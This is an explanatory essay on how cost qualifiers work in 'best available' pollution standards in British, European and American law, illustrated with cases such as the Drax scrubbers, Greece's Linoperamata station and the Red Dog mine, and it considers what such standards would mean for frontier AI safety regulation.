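# Cost qualifiers in "best available" standards and what they would mean for frontier AI safety rules

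## What a "best available" standard requires and where cost enters it

A "best available" standard is a legal duty to protect people or the environment as well as the best methods in an industry allow. Most examples come from pollution law. Officials study how the cleanest cement works or power stations run, work out how little they emit, and use that figure to set limits for the rest of the industry. In Europe the usual name is best available techniques, or BAT. In *Best Available Techniques (BAT) for Preventing and Controlling Industrial Pollution* (2018), the OECD, a body of mostly rich countries, described versions of the standard in Russia, Korea, the United States, the European Union, India, China and New Zealand.

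In practice, a "best available" standard is seldom absolute. Many laws that use one let the expense of a measure count against it, sometimes explicitly and sometimes only through a definition. The words that allow this are cost qualifiers. Two statutes that both require the "best" can therefore impose very different obligations, depending on who may argue that a measure is too expensive, and when.

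### Limits set by harm and limits set by method

Lawmakers who want cleaner air can use a harm-based or a technology-based standard. For a harm-based standard, they decide how much pollution people can breathe safely and hold the total below that level. For a technology-based standard, they find out what good equipment can do and require every plant to do as well. The legal scholar Morag-Levine (2024), in *Uniform and Locally Tailored Emissions Standards*, illustrates the difference with plants that make ethanol for fuel. These plants give off vapours that contribute to smog, and scrubbers can capture much of the vapour. Under a uniform technology standard, every ethanol plant installs scrubbers. If the requirement depends on local air quality, a plant in clean countryside may need none. Many real rules combine the two approaches by naming a technology but setting stricter requirements in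 some places than in others.

Harm-based limits are appealing because they require only what is needed to protect health. Senator Edmund Muskie, the main force behind the American Clean Air Act of 1970, wanted Congress to decide what protects people's health without limiting itself to what industry found feasible. In 1967, he had also objected to national limits that would be the same for a plant in New York and one in Death Valley.

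To set a limit based on harm, regulators have to know how much harm a given amount of pollution does. In 1970 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list toxic air pollutants and to limit each so as to leave "an ample margin of safety". Many of these substances were suspected of causing cancer even at very low concentrations, so nobody could say with confidence what level was safe, and a literal reading might have meant closing plants. Over the next eighteen years the agency listed eight pollutants and set standards for seven, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, recounted in *State of New Jersey v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008). In 1990 Congress listed 189 substances in the statute itself and based the limits on what existing plants had achieved. A new plant had to match at least the best-controlled similar plant, and most existing plants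 had to match the average of the best-performing 12 percent. Officials can establish those figures by measuring plants' emissions, without first working out how many cancers a tonne of benzene causes.

Congress had already faced the same choice over water in 1972. The House of Representatives preferred rules based on the quality of each river, the Senate wanted national technology limits, and they agreed to use both. Supporters of the Senate's plan expected it to put competitors on an equal footing and to end "pollution havens", places that attract factories with lax requirements. According to *Technology-based standards*, a legal account of the episode, they also expected it to save work, because EPA could set requirements once for each industry instead of fifty states setting them factory by factory. Wagner, in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* (2000), adds the moral argument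 that firms ought to do their best when public health is at stake. EPA (1980) applied this logic even to exceptions. Under its rule for steam power stations, a station's effect on the water receiving its discharge was irrelevant to whether it could get a variance, meaning permission to miss the national limit.

Technology-based standards can require too little or too much. If the best equipment in use is poor, every factory can comply while its neighbours still fall ill. Congress therefore added a later check on the health risk that remained after the 1990 controls, and European law requires stricter permit conditions where the best techniques would leave an area's air or water below its legal quality standard. A uniform rule can also force a firm to spend heavily where its pollution would have hurt almost nobody. The case for a cost qualifier is most persuasive here, because a firm that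 isn't allowed to argue that its pollution is harmless has good reason to argue that the controls are too expensive.

### What the words mean

The European Union defines the key words one at a time in its Industrial Emissions Directive, *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2010), which it amended in 2024.

"Techniques" covers both the technology used in a plant and the way the operator designs, builds, maintains, runs and decommissions the plant. A maintenance routine or a plant layout can therefore be a best available technique.

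"Best" means most effective in achieving a high general level of protection for the environment as a whole, including human health and the climate. Cost plays no part in this definition. Because the standard covers the environment as a whole, a filter that cleaned the air but discharged sludge into a river might not qualify.

Nearly all the restrictions on what counts come from the word "available". A technique is available only if it has been developed on a scale that lets the industry adopt it "under economically and technically viable conditions, taking into consideration the costs and advantages", and if the operator has reasonable access to it. It need not be used or produced anywhere in Europe. A promising method that nobody has yet developed commercially is classed separately as an "emerging technique" and does not set the general limit.

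Whether a limit is "achievable" depends on the individual plant. European officials first agree on the range of emissions that plants reach when they use the best techniques. Since the 2024 amendments, the operator then analyses whether its plant can meet the strict end of that range, and the permitting authority must set the "strictest achievable" limit after considering the whole range. The authority may not dictate the equipment, so the operator may meet the limit another way. American statutes refer to cost more explicitly. The water law at issue in the D.C. Circuit's *Weyerhaeuser Company v. Costle* (1978) called for the "best available technology economically achievable", and under the Clean Air Act's "best available control technology" standard, officials decide what a new plant can achieve only after weighing energy, environmental and economic impacts.

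### Three places for cost

In an invented example, an industry can choose among three filters. One removes 80 percent of a pollutant and costs €1 million, another removes 95 percent for €3 million, and the most effective removes 99 percent for €20 million. A law that requires the best available filter could make cost relevant at any of three points.

Cost can enter through the definition of "available". The officials who study the industry conclude that €20 million is not economically viable for a typical plant, so the 99 percent filter is not "available" and the 95 percent filter becomes the best available. They make this judgement once, for the whole industry. It is easy to miss because the permit will state that the plant uses the best available technique and will not mention the 99 percent filter.

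Lawmakers can instead put cost in a separate proviso. The 99 percent filter then counts as the best available, but the duty to install it lapses if the cost is excessive or unreasonable, depending on the proviso's wording. The best-known proviso is "not entailing excessive costs", which European governments adopted in 1984 and Britain in 1990. This approach at least makes the argument about cost explicit. Its effect depends heavily on whether officials settle that argument for the whole industry or reopen it with every applicant.

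Alternatively, the law can set a firm limit for everyone and grant exemptions afterwards. For example, an old plant whose awkward layout would triple the usual cost of the filter could apply for a weaker limit. The Industrial Emissions Directive calls this a derogation. The authority may grant one only where the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics would make the cost disproportionate to the environmental benefit, so an operator's general lack of money is not a ground. The authority must put its reasons in writing and review them at least every four years.

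A statute can use more than one of these devices, and the European directive now has cost both in its definition of "available" and in its derogation. Deleting a proviso may change less than it appears to. McCubbin (2005) argues that even where the law requires no formal comparison, whether a technology is "feasible" or "available" depends on whether its costs are worth its benefits "in some vague sense". If that is right, as the European definition suggests, a legislature that deletes every mention of cost mostly leaves the question of cost to whoever interprets "available".

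### From "best practicable means" to "best available techniques"

Cost qualifiers on "best" date back to at least 1861 in British law. The Salmon Fishery Act of that year excused a person who let harmful matter into a river if they had used "the best practicable means, within a reasonable cost" to make it harmless. Parliament was still using nearly the same words in the Salmon and Freshwater Fisheries Act 1975.

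The phrase was used longest in air pollution law. From 1863, Parliament required alkali works, which made industrial chemicals, to condense the hydrochloric acid gas they gave off, and a national inspectorate supervised them. An amending act in 1874 set a fixed limit of a fifth of a grain of the acid per cubic foot of escaping air, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate*. The act also gave works a wider, open-ended duty to use the best practicable means to prevent discharges of noxious gases.

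Pontin's *Nuisance Law, Regulation, and the Invention of Prototypical Pollution Abatement Technology* shows how open-ended the standard can be. The Alkali Acts never defined "best practicable means" and no court ever ruled on it, so the inspectors decided what it meant. The first two chief inspectors, Angus Smith and Alfred Fletcher, regarded this as a strength. They compared the duty to an elastic band, which an inspector could keep tight as knowledge improved, whereas a fixed figure would go slack. For a while they were right. Smith researched cleaner processes, pressed manufacturers to build laboratories, and won praise from both the manufacturers and the landowners downwind.

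In the cement industry, the standard also lagged behind the technology. Fletcher took an interest in an 1886 trial at a lead works that used electric charge to remove dust from smoke. The inspectorate did not accept the method as best practicable means for cement until 1935, about fifty years later, a delay Pontin attributes to slow inspectors and a resistant industry. In 1962 a member of Parliament presented a petition with 13,500 signatures from Kent, where cement dust was settling on gardens, washing and food. The government replied that the difficulty was technical, because the local clay was too salty for the equipment to work. Pontin thinks this was only part of the truth. Low-salt clay existed, but it had become scarce and expensive, and nobody in authority wanted to say openly that the question was who should pay for it. One industry does not prove a general rule, but this case suggests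 that the word "practicable" can let officials present a dispute about cost as a technical problem.

Germany had meanwhile built its law around *Stand der Technik*, the state of the art, which it applied uniformly to all similar plants. Both traditions shaped the 1984 European directive on industrial air pollution. According to Morag-Levine, Britain agreed to the directive only after the other governments added "not entailing excessive cost" to the phrase "best available technology". A 1996 directive dropped that proviso and moved cost into the definition of "available". The derogation followed in 2010, and Morag-Levine thinks it was probably another concession to Britain.

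### Frontier AI developers and their safety measures

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Lawmakers usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train a model, sometimes together with its cost or the company's revenue. Lawmakers are worried about large-scale harms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. It reports that the current American bills set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The bills cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover the loss of human control over the AI itself.

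A safety measure is anything a developer does to lower such risks. Before release, a developer can test whether a model could help build a weapon or break into computer systems. It can also filter out dangerous requests and answers, and guard the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model works, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any filters. Finally, it can delay or restrict a model's release. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, after the model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems. The costs of these measures differ in kind as well as size. Testing takes staff and computing time, filters turn away some legitimate customers, and a delayed release gives up revenue and perhaps a lead over competitors.

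In a safety framework, a developer publishes which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. CSIS found that all nine schemes include a duty or commitment to keep such a framework, along with risk assessment, mitigation and some form of publication. California and New York have made this law. But a developer can meet a duty to have and publish a plan without matching the best plan anyone has.

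The case for going further is much the same as the one that persuaded Congress in 1990. A harm-based rule for AI would require estimating how likely a particular model is to contribute to a catastrophe, and there is no long record of such events to base an estimate on. It is easier to find out what the most careful developer does and require the others to do the same. But the comparison with factories has limits. Inspectors can measure a factory's emissions, but nobody has an equivalent way to measure a model's danger, so any ranking of safety measures is uncertain. There are also too few frontier developers for an "average of the best 12 percent" to be meaningful. And many of the measures are so new that regulators applying European law might class them as emerging techniques and never consider their cost.

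Those difficulties affect any "best available" rule for AI. Considering cost adds another, because the company asking for relief will usually know far more than the regulator about what a measure costs and what the company would lose by adopting it. Yet a rule that ignored cost could require a developer to spend enormous sums on a very small reduction in risk. If AI law required the best available safety measures, should cost excuse a developer from any of them?

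## "Not entailing excessive costs": the British and European formula

European governments wrote "excessive costs" into their common air pollution law in 1984, in a directive prompted by dying forests in West Germany. According to the Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Manual of European Environmental Policy* (2012), the West German government asked its partners in June 1982 for a basic law against air pollution. The European Commission, which drafts European legislation, made a proposal in April 1983. Under it, national authorities would license large industrial plants only if the operators took all appropriate measures "in accordance with the state of the art". The phrase was close to West Germany's *Stand der Technik* and contained no cost qualifier.

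The governments weakened the text before agreeing to it. They replaced "state of the art" with "the best available technology not entailing excessive costs", the formula known as BATNEEC. They also dropped five categories of food processing plant and delayed the start date by three years, to June 1987. The Commission had wanted governments to set Europe-wide emission limits by qualified majority, but they insisted on a unanimous vote. That may have mattered as much as the cost clause, because a single government could now block a common limit. The governments then took almost five years to agree on limits for power stations and other large combustion plants.

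### What the 1984 directive required

Article 4 of the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive on the combating of air pollution from industrial plants* (1984) allowed an authority to license a new plant only if it was satisfied that the operator had taken all appropriate preventive measures, including the best available technology, "provided that the application of such measures does not entail excessive costs". The plant also had to cause no significant air pollution and stay within any emission limits, and the authority had to take air quality limits into account. None of these further conditions mentioned cost, so on paper, excessive cost could not justify exceeding an emission limit.

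But the floor existed only where the governments had set a limit. Under Article 8 they would do so "if necessary", basing the limit on BATNEEC and on the nature, quantity and harmfulness of the emissions. So cost could count twice, first when governments set a limit for an industry and again when an official decided what equipment a particular plant needed.

Existing plants, meaning those built, authorised or operating before July 1987, faced much less strict rules. Article 13 required only that governments have "policies and strategies" for the "gradual adaptation" of these plants to the best available technology, and it set no deadline. Governments were to consider a plant's technical characteristics, rate of use, remaining life and volume of emissions, along with the desirability of avoiding excessive costs for the plant, with particular regard to the economic situation of firms in its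 category. New plants had to use the best available technology unless its cost was excessive, whereas for existing plants cost was one of the considerations from the start.

There is a reasonable argument for treating old plants more leniently. Hilson (1995), in *Pollution Control and the Rule of Law*, points out that the designers of a new plant can build in pollution control fairly cheaply, while the owner of an old one has to add equipment or alter the process. Critics reply that this leniency is unfair to new competitors and keeps dirty technology in use.

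The directive did not define "excessive", and Article 4 did not specify whose costs mattered or what officials should compare them with. A recital, an explanatory statement at the front of the directive, referred to excessive costs "for the undertaking concerned", which suggests that the individual company's costs mattered. Article 13 referred instead to the finances of the whole category of companies.

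### Who decided in Britain

Parliament adopted the formula in section 7 of the *Environmental Protection Act 1990*, changing "technology" to "techniques". The new word covered the number, training and supervision of staff and the design and upkeep of buildings, so an inspector could object to how a plant was run as well as to its equipment. Operators had to use BATNEEC to prevent the release of listed substances or, where that was not practicable, to minimise releases and make them harmless.

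Officials applied the duty by writing specific conditions into each plant's authorisation, and the Act added a general condition that the operator must use BATNEEC for any aspect of the process that those conditions did not regulate. An operator who had persuaded an inspector to accept an undemanding condition therefore had no further BATNEEC duty on that aspect until the inspector changed the condition. As in the European directive, operators also had to comply with official emission limits and air quality standards, and this requirement had no cost proviso.

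Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Pollution, a national body, regulated the most seriously polluting processes, and local councils regulated air pollution from other processes. Both worked from official guidance on what counted as BATNEEC in each industry. The environment minister Tim Yeo told Parliament that his department and the chief inspector consulted widely with industry before issuing this guidance (Hansard, 1993). Operators could appeal if they thought an official had applied BATNEEC wrongly.

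The environment department's 1993 general guide, which Hilson examined, told inspectors to weigh the cost of the best techniques for a new process against the environmental damage from that process. They were not to consider the company's financial health. For an existing process, inspectors also had to consider the economic circumstances of the industry, and the guide did not rule out looking at the company's own finances. It added that costs might be excessive "in relation to the nature of the industry". Hilson thought this could refer to the industry's profits, its position in world markets, or how its costs of cutting pollution compared with those of other industries. He thought the guidance on cost was too vague to produce consistent decisions across the country, although the sector notes gave every plant in an industry the same starting point. Some inspectors reportedly just applied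 those notes as written.

### Excessive for whom?

Pearce and Brisson (1993), in *BATNEEC*, distinguish a "corporate-burden" reading of the formula, which concerns the cost to the company, from a "national-burden" reading, which concerns the cost to the country and makes sense only alongside what the country gains. Sorrell (2002), in *The meaning of BATNEEC*, sees a similar choice as central to the British experience. Regulators could compare the cost with the value of the harm avoided (a cost-benefit test) or consider whether a firm or its industry could bear the cost and survive (an affordability test).

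The choice between an affordability test and a cost-benefit test can reverse the result. Suppose a filter would cost a smelter €3 million a year and prevent €5 million of damage to its neighbours' health and crops. The filter passes a cost-benefit test, but if the smelter makes only €1 million in profit, an affordability test would excuse it. A very profitable smelter in empty country could easily afford the same filter, but the filter might prevent only €500,000 of damage there, so a cost-benefit test would excuse that smelter.

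Hilson identified two economic problems with considering a company's financial health. Doing so can keep inefficient companies in business, and a company in trouble may be the one that could cut pollution most cheaply. He reported that Pearce and Brisson preferred cost-benefit analysis and thought that without it BATNEEC would produce the best level of emissions only by chance. Hilson did not find this argument decisive because he had doubts about cost-benefit analysis itself.

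British ministers never settled on one reading, so a company could find official support for whichever one suited it. In 1993 Yeo described the aim as adequate protection without "an unacceptable burden on industry", which sounds like a test of affordability. In 2003 another minister, Lord Sainsbury, told the House of Lords that BATNEEC "balances the cost to the operator against the benefits to the environment" (Hansard, 2003).

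Either test also needs figures, but Sorrell observes that the regulators lacked resources and depended on industry for information. An inspector who wanted to know what a new process would cost, or whether an industry could afford it, had to ask people with a reason to overstate the cost. The decision fell to the official responsible for the individual site, who had to make a potentially controversial financial judgement with little information. According to *Emission control*, in the trade magazine Process Engineering, some companies were jokingly said to prefer CATNAP, the "cheapest available technology narrowly avoiding prosecution".

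### Sulphur scrubbers at British power stations

British regulators faced all these difficulties when they had to decide whether coal-fired power stations should remove sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, from their smoke. The usual kind of flue gas desulphurisation plant, or scrubber, sprays the smoke with a slurry of crushed limestone, which captures more than 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide and turns it into gypsum. The idea had already been tested, as Battersea power station in London had an early version in 1933 (Longhurst, Heath and Gibbs 1995, *Acid dispersion abatement*).

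In 1986 the government authorised the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned generator, to fit scrubbers to 6,000 megawatts (MW) of existing plant, beginning at Drax in Yorkshire. The budget was £600 million, with another £180 million to replace lost output, because scrubbers reduce a station's efficiency by 2 to 4 percent. The 1988 directive on large combustion plants committed Britain to cutting sulphur dioxide emissions from such plants by 20 percent from 1980 levels by 1993, 40 percent by 1998 and 60 percent by 2003. The plan grew to at least 12,000 MW. By 1995 only about 6,000 MW had scrubbers in place or under construction, 4,000 of it at Drax and 2,000 at Ratcliffe-on-Soar.

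The cost clause came too late to explain the missing half. The Environmental Protection Act was still a bill in April 1990, when the government announced a reduction to 8,000 MW, just after it had broken up the Generating Board for privatisation. When members of Parliament complained in May, the energy minister replied that 8,000 MW would be enough to meet the European target for 1998 (Hansard, 1990). He said of the directive, "It is for the generators to decide how to comply with it," and did not argue that the cost was excessive.

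The plan lost another 2,000 MW as gas replaced coal. AEA Technology's *Evaluation of the Air Quality Strategy* records that new gas stations turned about 55 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, compared with 35 percent for conventional stations. By the end of the 1990s, gas, coal and nuclear power had roughly equal shares of the market. Burning less coal also cut sulphur emissions. The two big private generators, National Power and PowerGen, together emitted less than 80 percent of their sulphur dioxide allowance for 1993, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1994), so they needed no more scrubbers to stay within it. At Ferrybridge, £250 million had been set aside at privatisation for a scrubber, which received permission in 1993. Two years later there was still no progress, so a shortage of money can hardly have been the obstacle.

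Longhurst and colleagues accordingly blame privatisation and the new electricity market. Pollution law still played some part. AEA Technology notes that the cost of scrubbers for new coal stations was one reason companies chose gas, and it considers the permit system based on BATNEEC the main reason for the scrubbers that were installed. The second claim is hard to accept in full, because the government had authorised the first scrubbers at Drax four years before the Act. AEA Technology's evidence on dust is stronger, and it suggests that BATNEEC could force improvements when regulators used it. A 1996 notice required coal and oil stations to meet a limit of 50 milligrams per cubic metre by 2001, and the evaluation found no other law that could explain the resulting cuts.

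At Drax the argument about cost continued after the scrubbers were working. Generators now bid every day to sell electricity to a central pool, which took the lowest bids, and a scrubber reportedly added 30 percent to the cost of generation. Longhurst and colleagues report that Drax sometimes ran with its scrubbers off so that it could bid lower. But according to government figures in Hansard (1995), the first two scrubber units at Drax ran for 98 percent of the time their boilers ran between February and December 1994, and a planned inspection explained most of the rest. If the operator did switch them off to win sales, it probably didn't do so often in those months.

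The 98 percent figure does not count the hours when a boiler with a scrubber stood idle because a dirtier station had underbid it. Such idling seems to have been the larger problem, and it lasted. In Hansard (2003) Eric Illsley, the MP for Barnsley Central, put the extra cost to Drax at £30 million a year. The environment minister, Michael Meacher, agreed that coal burning had risen at stations without scrubbers and fallen at stations with them, and called the result "perverse".

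A minister said in Hansard (1994) that inspectors could order the generators to use their abatement equipment if it was "not excessively costly to run". A month later he applied the same condition to installing scrubbers. A generator could therefore argue about cost both before building a scrubber and before running it. Each company also had a sulphur quota for all its stations together. It could take the market into account when dividing this quota among them, as long as every station met its own permit.

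The cost clause had its clearest effect later. In 1999 the Environment Agency, which had taken over from the inspectorate, reviewed the stations' permits. It concluded that a scrubber became economically viable once a station ran above a load factor of 40 percent, meaning that it produced more than 40 percent of what it could by running at full power all year. Operators that wanted to run a station without a scrubber above this level after September 2001 had to submit a case that doing so was consistent with BATNEEC. The operators of twelve stations submitted cases in May and June 2000.

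The Agency neither accepted nor rejected the companies' cases, because new electricity trading rules were about to change the market and it thought the economics too uncertain to judge. It was still reviewing the cases in July 2003, according to a written answer to Parliament, which included no station's load factor because operators did not have to report it. Three years therefore passed without a ruling, even though the test was fairly precise and included a number, and companies with weak cases benefited from the delay as much as those with strong ones. Britain's total sulphur dioxide emissions had already fallen to 76 percent below their 1980 level by 2000, but scrubbers at these stations could have reduced them further during the delay.

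### The Greek power station

The European Court of Justice had a chance to define "excessive" in a case about an oil-burning power station at Linoperamata in Crete. The state electricity company, DEI, had installed the first units between 1965 and 1974. By the Commission's figures, the station emitted 14,000 to 16,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, almost all of the island's total. After a complaint about the pollution, the Commission began asking questions in 1998, and in 2003 it took Greece to court for failing to adapt the station under Article 13.

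According to the CJEU's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v Hellenic Republic* (2005), Greece argued that the directive did not define the best available technology or give a deadline, that the air around the station was excellent, and that Greece had already reduced the sulphur in the fuel and begun replacing burners. It also argued that DEI could not have afforded more, because it had made losses from 1998 to 2000, lacked the cash for large investments and had become profitable only in 2001. The Commission answered that cost was just one of the factors in Article 13, that Greece had had many years to spread the cost, and that DEI's accounts for 2002 showed it could pay.

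The Court ruled against Greece. Sulphur dioxide harms health and ecosystems, so the duty to reduce it did not depend on how clean the surrounding air was. The fuel at Linoperamata contained 2.6 percent sulphur, while plants around Athens used fuel with 0.7 percent and the cleanest on the market had 0.4 percent.

Both sides accepted that changing to fuel with about 1 percent sulphur would have cost a one-off €3 million plus about €6 million a year. The Court held that these sums were not excessive, given DEI's financial situation and its roughly 6.7 million customers. Spread evenly, the annual cost is about 90 cents per customer.

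This was an affordability test. The Court did not put a value on the harm from the sulphur or ask whether preventing it was worth €6 million a year. It looked beyond the company's recent losses to the number of customers who could share the expense, which makes it hard for any large utility to argue that it cannot afford to comply. The case is a limited precedent, though. The Court had figures for fuel with 1 percent sulphur, not for the cleanest fuel, so it never had to decide what cost would be excessive. The judgment also came eighteen years after the directive took effect. According to the Institute for European Environmental Policy, only one other case under the directive had reached judgment, and it concerned Belgium's failure to pass the necessary laws.

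### From BATNEEC to BAT

By then European governments had already agreed on a replacement. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/61/EC concerning integrated pollution prevention and control* (1996) required "best available techniques" and left out the words about excessive costs. Process Engineering reported that the new regime "gets rid of the NEEC". But the directive's definition of "available" included the test of economic viability that European law still uses, and Sorrell concludes that this definition retained the idea of excessive cost.

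The new directive's definition refers to viability in "the relevant industrial sector", so a technique that the industry can afford counts as available even if one weak company can't pay for it. Officials writing a permit could consider a plant's technical characteristics, its location and the local environment, but the list did not include the owner's finances. Existing plants had eight years from the date the directive took effect to comply, in place of "gradual adaptation" with no end date. Operators gained on one point, because officials now had to take local conditions into account when they set limits. Greece's argument about clean local air had failed under the old directive.

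In Britain, Lord Sainsbury described BATNEEC as a balance between the operator's costs and the environmental benefits, and six weeks later another minister described the new standard, BAT, in nearly the same terms. Regulators would still apply it site by site, but now with European guidance for each industry. The British regulators' *IPPC Horizontal Guidance Note for Environmental Assessment and Appraisal of BAT* gave applicants a method for calculating the cost of each technique and guidelines for weighing costs against benefits. A power company that had argued under BATNEEC that a scrubber cost too much for what it achieved could make much the same argument under the new law, and the regulator would still need the company's figures to answer it.

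## "Achievable" after economic impacts: the American formula

In 1977 Congress amended the American Clean Air Act to require large new plants in areas with clean air to use the best available control technology, or BACT. Officials consider cost, among other things, when they decide what a plant can achieve, and the standard has no separate proviso about excessive costs. The same requirement applies to existing plants that make changes that significantly raise their emissions. It covers 28 kinds of plant, such as steel mills and oil refineries, if they could emit at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year, and any other plant that could emit at least 250 tons.

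### What Congress wrote

Section 169(3) of the Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *§ 7479. Definitions*, defines BACT as "an emission limitation based on the maximum degree of reduction of each pollutant" that the permitting authority "determines is achievable" for the plant. The authority, usually a state agency, decides case by case, "taking into account energy, environmental, and economic impacts and other costs".

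An "emission limitation" is normally a number, so a company can choose how to meet it. Officials start from the largest possible reduction because the definition says "maximum", but they can settle for less after weighing the listed impacts. The definition also covers production processes and cleaner fuels, so officials can consider more than filters and scrubbers.

The American cost qualifier is vaguer than the British one. Officials must take economic impacts into account, but Congress did not specify how much weight to give them, whose finances matter, or what to compare a cost with. BATNEEC required a cost to be "excessive" before it excused anyone. The American wording alone would allow a state agency to treat a fairly modest cost as decisive, and because agencies decide plant by plant, every applicant can ask for that treatment.

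Two limits apply regardless of cost. BACT may never allow more pollution than EPA's national standards for new plants and for toxic air pollutants. A state must also refuse a permit if the plant would push pollution in the surrounding air above a legal limit, however good its controls are.

### Starting from the strictest control

Congress left EPA to work out a method. According to EPA (2015), the agency's December 1978 guidelines described a "bottom-up" approach. The applicant proposed a base case, presented stricter alternatives, and defended its choice by showing that each alternative would have unreasonable energy, environmental or economic impacts. In an early memorandum, EPA reasoned that case-by-case decisions would take up too much of the regulators' time if the applicant did not do this work.

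So the applicant already had the burden of proof, formally. But the applicant also chose the base case, which became the limit if nobody challenged it. In June 1986 EPA set up a task force because of growing concern about how well its permit programmes were working. In December 1987 the agency introduced the "top-down" method, which EPA (1990) explained in a draft workshop manual.

The applicant begins by listing every available control that has a practical chance of working at the plant. The list has to include methods used in other countries or in other industries with similar exhaust gases, cleaner production processes, and combinations of these. In one of the manual's examples, a factory that coats electronic resistors has four basic options. Three of them can be combined with one another, so the factory has to consider eight options in all. The applicant can leave out methods still in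 pilot testing and, usually, different kinds of plant. For example, EPA has not required companies that want to build a coal-fired power station to consider a gas turbine instead, although a state may do so. Leaving out other kinds of plant can exclude the largest reduction in emissions before anyone has discussed its cost.

Next, the applicant rules out controls that are technically infeasible, supporting each exclusion with physical, chemical or engineering evidence. EPA tries to keep cost out of this step. If money would solve a technical problem, the control counts as feasible, and the applicant has to object to the cost later. British ministers would have had difficulty using their explanation for the dust in Kent at this step, because cement makers could have bought less salty clay at a higher price.

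The applicant then ranks the remaining controls by how much pollution they remove. The same device can appear in the ranking at several levels of performance. A scrubber that is too expensive to run at 98 percent efficiency may still be reasonable at 90 to 95 percent, so rejecting the highest setting does not rule out the scrubber.

Cost can eliminate a control only at the fourth step. The applicant either accepts the control at the top of the list or tries to show that its energy, environmental or economic impacts make it inappropriate for the plant. If the agency agrees, the reasons go into the public record and the applicant moves down to the next control. The fifth step is to select the most effective control still on the list.

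EPA limits the arguments that an applicant can make about cost. It presumes that if one plant has borne the cost of a control, similar plants can too, so the applicant has to show how its own plant differs. The manual's example is a scrubber in a dry region, where the plant would have to bring in large amounts of water from far away. Applicants generally should not argue that they cannot afford a control, because its cost is part of "the overall cost of doing business". They also cannot reject a control just because it would make the surrounding air only slightly cleaner. The method therefore mostly compares a plant's costs with what similar plants have paid, rather than testing whether the plant can afford the control or whether the benefits justify the cost.

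That comparison has a weakness. In limited circumstances, an applicant can avoid a control even though its cost is normal for that type of control, if agencies have seldom required it and its cost per ton is far above what they have recently accepted. If an agency has been lenient, the next applicant can more easily argue that a better control is disproportionately expensive.

Even so, the starting point matters a great deal. If an applicant offers no evidence about cost, the top-down method requires the strictest control, whereas a bottom-up review could easily accept the one the applicant proposed. The top-down method therefore puts the burden of producing evidence on the side that wants to do less, which also has most of the information. British inspectors, by contrast, often needed a company's figures before they could justify asking for more. Under the top-down method, companies that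 accept the strictest control also don't have to supply cost figures for the alternatives.

American officials still depend on applicants' cost estimates. EPA expects these to be accurate only to within about 30 percent and normally asks for detailed figures only if an estimate looks excessive.

Many state agencies follow the method, and Michigan DEQ's *A Summary of the EPA Instructions For Conducting a BACT Analysis* repeats its five steps. But neither the Act nor EPA's regulations require it, and the gas pipeline industry has criticized it on that ground. INGAA's *Options for Addressing EPA's Best Available Control Technology Top-Down Policy* criticizes EPA for adopting the policy internally, without asking for public comment, and looks for ways to challenge it.

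### Average and incremental cost

EPA measures economic impact mainly in dollars per ton of pollutant removed, a unit with no equivalent for AI risk. EPA calculates this figure in two ways. The average cost is a control's annual cost, including a share of the purchase price, divided by the tons it removes each year compared with no controls. The incremental cost is the extra annual cost of using a control instead of the next less effective one, divided by the extra tons removed.

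Suppose a plant would emit 1,000 tons a year without controls and has two to choose from.

| | Tons removed per year | Annual cost | Cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control B | 300 | $150,000 | $500 |
| Control A | 900 | $1,800,000 | $2,000 |
| Moving from B to A | 600 more | $1,650,000 more | $2,750 |

Suppose also that the agency has recently required similar plants to install controls costing up to $2,500 a ton. With the same engineering and prices, the plant's emissions then depend on which cost measure the agency uses. If it uses the average cost of $2,000, control A is acceptable and the plant will emit 100 tons a year. If it uses the incremental cost of $2,750, control A is too expensive, so the plant will install control B and emit 700 tons a year.

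Incremental cost is worth checking because cheap early tons can keep the average low even when the last tons are expensive. A third control that removes 920 tons for $2.3 million would pass, since its average cost is exactly $2,500 a ton. But compared with control A, it removes only 20 more tons for another $500,000, which is $25,000 per additional ton.

Incremental cost can mislead as well. If the $2,500 benchmark is an average from other plants, it shouldn't be compared with control A's incremental cost, because the last tons removed at those plants may also have cost more than $2,500. EPA warns in the manual that "undue focus on incremental cost effectiveness" can make a control look unreasonably expensive when its average cost is quite normal. It wants applicants to calculate both figures and not to reject a control on incremental cost alone.

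The incremental figure also depends on what else is on the list. If the list also included a control that removes 850 tons for $1.3 million, control A's last 50 tons would cost $10,000 each, even though control A itself had not changed. Rejecting control A would then do fairly little damage, because the plant would still remove 850 tons. Rejecting the top control does the most damage when the next one removes far less, as B does compared with A.

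A company can also manipulate average cost by predicting that its plant will run less. Suppose control A costs $1.8 million however much the plant runs. If the company predicts that the plant will run for only half the year, the predicted removal falls to 450 tons and the average cost doubles to $4,000 per ton. If the prediction could decide the outcome, the company must accept it as an enforceable condition of the permit, or EPA will assume the highest possible emissions.

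Officials use incremental cost in their decisions. The EPA Environmental Appeals Board's *Inter-Power of New York, Inc* (1994) describes how EPA's regional office decided that a planned coal-fired plant need not burn coal averaging less than 1.87 percent sulphur. The office relied partly on the incremental cost of lower-sulphur coal. It also found that the plant's proposed sulphur dioxide limit was the lowest for any such plant in the Northeast, except one with an unusual source of coal. Massachusetts questioned the data behind the decision.

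### The generator at the Red Dog mine

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004) arose from a dispute over one diesel generator for the Red Dog zinc mine, about 100 miles north of the Arctic Circle. The mine was the largest private employer in its region and paid a quarter of the area's wages. In 1996 its owner, Cominco, began a project, partly funded by the state of Alaska, to raise zinc production by 40 percent. Cominco needed more electricity and eventually asked to add a seventh generator.

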